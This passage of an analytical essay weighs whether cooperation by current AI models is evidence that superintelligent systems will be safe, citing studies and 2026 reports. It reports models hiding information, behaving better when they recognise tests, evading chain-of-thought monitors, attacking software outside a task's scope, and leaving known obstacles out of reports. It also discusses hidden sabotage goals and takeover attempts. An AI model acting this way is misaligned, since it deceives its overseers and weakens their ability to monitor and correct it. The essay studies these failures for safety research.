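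According to the essay, developers can also get competence from badly designed training. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still learns something useful. But developers get good values only from training that rewards those values fairly precisely, and a model that tells its graders what they like to hear may score higher than an honest one.

This is a good reason to expect small flaws in values to last longer than small flaws in ability, but a weaker reason to expect collapse. While people can still observe and retrain a system, their reactions provide outside feedback on its values, though by the essay's reasoning any mismatch that remains when supervision ends will tend to stay. A lasting flaw also need not grow, and the harm it does depends on how much the system's options change.

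### Whether alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. He started from a remark in a technical paper that reward models, which score a system's answers, usually handle unfamiliar cases better than the system itself. He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models can work even as small additions to a large model. He also cites young children, who know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

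Human values also appear throughout the text that language models learn from, so a model learns them as it learns about the world. Uncertainty about whether an outcome is good is easier to handle than uncertainty about how to build something, because a system can treat a doubtful outcome as bad and usually lose little, while assuming the worst won't help it build anything.

Millidge argues convincingly that a superintelligence would almost certainly know what people value. Soares doesn't deny this. The question is why that knowledge would motivate it, since humans understand what natural selection favoured without making it their goal. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the kind of system developers build, so he and Soares are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

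He also concedes that a system searching for high scores can find errors in the reward model. If the reward model badly overrates one plan in 1,000 and the system considers a million plans, about 1,000 will be overrated, and a system that chooses the highest-scoring plan is quite likely to choose one of those. Caution about uncertain cases helps only if the reward model can detect its own uncertainty.

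Experiments give Millidge some support. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of those conversations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a significant decline.

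When the added conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. This suggests that good conduct can spread well beyond the subject on which a model learned it. Earlier researchers had found that bad conduct can spread too, when models that learned to write insecure code began to deceive people and give harmful advice on other subjects.

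This evidence all concerns new subjects at roughly the same level of ability. A sharp left turn would be a large increase in ability, and Soares would expect these same results before it happened. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that a model's score on one alignment test is a poor predictor of its score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.11 across OpenAI models. If tests of existing models predict each other this poorly, people should be careful about inferring a superintelligence's behavior from any single test.

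### When defection pays and seems unobserved

The most direct way to tell whether a system cooperates out of prudence or care is to let it gain by defecting when it has reason to think nobody will find out. We would expect only the prudent system to defect. If a system cooperates in many such tests, either it cares about something other than its own gain or it suspects it is being tested.

That second possibility is hard to exclude. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. The two organisations measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After they trained two models to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against scheming, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

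But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the new training made these remarks more explicit. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions became more common when researchers removed the remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added them. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was therefore affecting the results, and some of the improvement may appear only during tests.

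Evaluation awareness weakens a good result more when a system recognises all the tests than when it recognises only some. Suppose a hostile system has an 80% chance of recognising a test, always behaves well if it does, and defects half the time if it doesn't. If it recognises each test independently, it has only a 12% chance of passing 20 tests, so passing them all raises the probability that a system is cooperative from 50% to 89%. If it recognises either all 20 or none because the tests look alike, it has an 80% chance of passing, and the same result raises the probability only to 56%, not much higher than after a single test.

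A bad result can also mislead, because a system that detects that nothing real is at stake may treat a simulated crime as part of a game. But a developer who takes a bad result too seriously loses some time and money, which is usually less harmful than trusting a good result too much.

### Stability across generations

If five successive generations of AI cooperate, a gradual decline in cooperation becomes less likely. Whether a sudden end to cooperation also becomes less likely depends on when it would happen.

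Suppose that ten doublings of capability separate the first highly capable system from superintelligence, and that there is a 50% chance cooperation lasts through all ten. Suppose also that if cooperation breaks down, it is equally likely to do so at any of the ten doublings. The probability that it lasts should then rise to 67% after five successful doublings and 91% after nine. But if cooperation could break down only at the last doubling, when systems can finally do without humans, the probability would still be 50% after nine successes. Soares's view is closer to this last case, though the breakdown he describes might come earlier.

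Successive generations of AI can also look equally cooperative because the tests didn't change. A little extra computing power that tempted an early model to stop cooperating may not tempt its successor, which has more to gain elsewhere. To compare generations fairly, researchers would have to offer larger rewards for uncooperative behavior as the systems improved.

Further training can also undo earlier success. In another part of the study with Apollo, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical future model. The Decoder reports that safety training suppressed the goal without fully erasing it. In a separate experiment, a safety-trained model's deceptive actions increased again after further training for performance alone. Since developers train every generation for performance, they have to recheck good results at each new stage.

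### Counterparts that adapt

Most tests present a system with a fixed set of situations. Trivedi and colleagues call for dynamic evaluation, in which the other parties adapt to the system, so the situations it faces depend partly on what it has already done. The score then reflects the behaviour of the other parties as well as the system's own.

Trivedi and colleagues set out what a valid test of this kind needs. The counterparts must adapt strategically, since random changes would make the score impossible to interpret. Each side will try to model the other's model of it, which could continue indefinitely, so researchers must choose how many levels to allow. They must also decide what sort of equilibrium they are measuring and make scores comparable across systems and groups of counterparts. Trivedi and colleagues find no existing method that does all of this. Tests of dangerous capabilities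 usually rely on scripted counterparts, and simulated worlds with many agents come closer to meeting the requirements.

For example, a system could negotiate for a year with simulated companies that retrain their agents every week. If the companies' share of the gains did not shrink as the system learned more about them, the system would have passed a harder test than any of the game experiments with scripted partners.

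Like pilots who rely on autopilot, radiologists who train with an AI system may lose skills. They may become less able to spot what the system misses, even while the joint score of doctor and machine stays high. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want evaluations to measure effects on human skill. The loss also matters for later systems, because people can't check them using skills they no longer have.

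Success with adapting counterparts would show that a system keeps cooperating when others learn about it and respond, but not what it would do if they had no effective response. Simulated companies are at best as capable as current AI, and a superintelligence might find ways to exploit them that no current system could have tried.

### Costly promises

If a system keeps a promise it would gain by breaking, the gain it gives up is the least that keeping its word could be worth to it. Suppose a system has promised to return computing power worth 10 units to it. If future good relations with the lender are worth 30 units to it, even a selfish system would return the computing power. But if the system knows that this is their last dealing and that nobody else will hear of it, self-interest no longer explains its honesty, and keeping its word must be worth at least 10 units to it.

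An AI that keeps a promise when breaking it would gain 10 units might still break it for 10,000. A superintelligence that could gain control of the world by breaking a promise would face a far larger temptation than any a developer can safely offer. Tests with rising stakes would help. If a system keeps its word at 10, 100 and 1,000 units, there is some reason to think it isn't just weighing the gain from breaking it, especially if it is equally reliable at each level. It is also difficult to know what a unit is worth to an AI, because a model that gives up computing power without hesitation may not have wanted it.

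### Readings of internal states

AI systems can behave the same way for different reasons, so researchers would like to see the reasons. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, describes two methods. Persona vectors come from comparing a model's internal activity on examples with and without some trait, such as flattery or malice. Researchers can use the difference to monitor the trait or to strengthen or weaken it. Activation oracles go further and use a language model trained to describe such internal activity.

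If a system passed up chances to defect and readings of this kind showed no sign of hostile planning, it would be less likely that the system was cooperating only out of prudence. The behavior and the readings would support each other best if the same methods had already detected dangerous motives that arose in other models without researchers planting them. But a measure of malice doesn't show what the model's concept of malice includes. A more capable system may represent its aims differently, so a reading that was reliable in one generation could mean little in the next.

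Such readings could also help predict how a system will act on tasks whose results people can't check. Carlsmith believes that tests of behaviour can be extremely powerful even without much understanding of a system's internal workings, as long as the system isn't scheming. Stronger evidence is needed if it is.

### A theory that predicts failures

All the evidence so far comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence, so applying it to a superintelligence requires extrapolation. Engineers regularly extrapolate, for example when they calculate the load that would make a new bridge collapse without having seen it happen. They can do this because they have a tested theory of materials.

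A theory of alignment would need to predict which systems will stop cooperating, and when. Suppose it correctly predicted which five of 20 models would defect once a certain option appeared. A random guess would be right about once in 15,500 tries. If the theory kept making correct predictions as models became more capable, people would have reason to trust it for models slightly more capable than those already tested. Soares says this kind of evidence could change his mind.

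The theory might still fail where it matters most, as Newton's laws do near the speed of light. But a good theory often gives some indication of its limits, which a record of good conduct doesn't. No theory of AI motivation yet comes close to this standard.

### The evidence in 2026

Some of the evidence is becoming harder to collect. Many language models reason in writing before they act, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use that reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

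Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI asked models to alter their written reasoning in various ways, to test how well they could control it. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also sometimes changed what it wrote when it knew someone was monitoring it.

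These findings don't show that Astra is hostile. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that they come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra raised about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol.

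Other tests found the opposite. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would attack targets outside the task's scope. Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of runs. The rate fell substantially when the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. But Astra's reasoning showed that it had often recognised the limits before going beyond them. So one measure of conduct improved while another became much worse over the same step in capability.

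Good conduct becomes weaker evidence of cooperation when a system's reasoning is harder to monitor. Suppose people are initially 50% confident that a system is cooperative, and a hostile system would reveal its intentions in its reasoning 90% of the time. A clean record then raises their confidence to 91%. If a hostile system would reveal its intentions only half the time, the same record raises their confidence to 67%, and if it would do so 10% of the time, to only 53%. People could therefore be less sure that Astra is cooperative than they were about its predecessor, even if Astra behaves better.

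OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, likewise said at the launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026). According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), several experts feared that Astra's reported design would become normal, and that other companies would take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

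Tests still catch some failures. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is an encouraging sign about both the tests and the company's willingness to act on them, but it doesn't show how many failures the tests missed. Anthropic's security incidents had already shown that tests before release can miss severe failures.

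OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's findings that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. It performed about as well on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he interprets similar scores as a sign that developers are falling behind on alignment. That may be too gloomy, since the scores could also mean that nothing has changed, and they aren't enough on their own to show which interpretation is right.

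### Whether any test could be decisive

Researchers should become more confident that early cooperation will carry over to later systems if systems keep cooperating as each large gain in capability gives them new ways to defect, and if they cooperate at least as reliably when they seem unaware that they are being tested. Confidence should rise further if readings of the systems' internal states match their behavior, and most of all if researchers had used a theory to correctly predict which systems would fail. It should fall if systems cooperate less as an attack becomes more likely to succeed, if they behave worse when they think nobody is watching, or if training for performance keeps undoing training for safety. Researchers have already seen small versions of the last two problems.

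If a system that had cooperated for years tried to seize control in a test as soon as it believed it would succeed, that single result would show that a long record of cooperation can end in a takeover attempt. It would be nearly decisive evidence against treating early success as proof that later systems are safe, though other designs might still do better.

A failed test could show decisively that a system won't cooperate, but it is hard to see how passing any test before superintelligence could show as decisively that it will. To find out what a system does when people can't stop it, testers would have to put it in that position, and then they couldn't stop it if it failed. They can only make the system believe that it is in that position, and the more capable it is, the more likely it is to recognize the pretence.

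People could still become fairly confident by combining different kinds of evidence. Suppose each of five findings is certain to be favourable if cooperation will carry over to later systems, but has only a 40% chance of being favourable if it won't. If the findings are independent, five favourable ones raise confidence that cooperation will carry over from 50% to 99%. But if there is also a 10% chance that a hostile system could make all of them look favourable, confidence rises only to 90%, and no number of further findings with the same weakness could raise it above 91%.
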